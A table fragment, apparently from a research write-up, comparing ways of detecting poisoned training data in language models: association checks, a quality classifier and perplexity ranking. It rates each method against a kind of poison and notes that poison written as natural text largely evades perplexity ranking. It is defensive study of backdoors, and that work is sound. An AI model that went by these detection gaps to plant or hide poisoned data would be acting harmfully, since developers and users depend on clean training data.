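| Poison already in the baseline | None | Association checks, then source records to find related text | Weak: no trial on a pretraining corpus |
| Indirect poison in garbled text | None for the trigger | Quality classifier | Caught every sample in one study, which gave no false-alarm rate (Bouaziz and colleagues) |
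| Indirect poison in more natural text | None for the trigger | Perplexity ranking | Weak: found 18 of 50 examples (Wallace and colleagues) |
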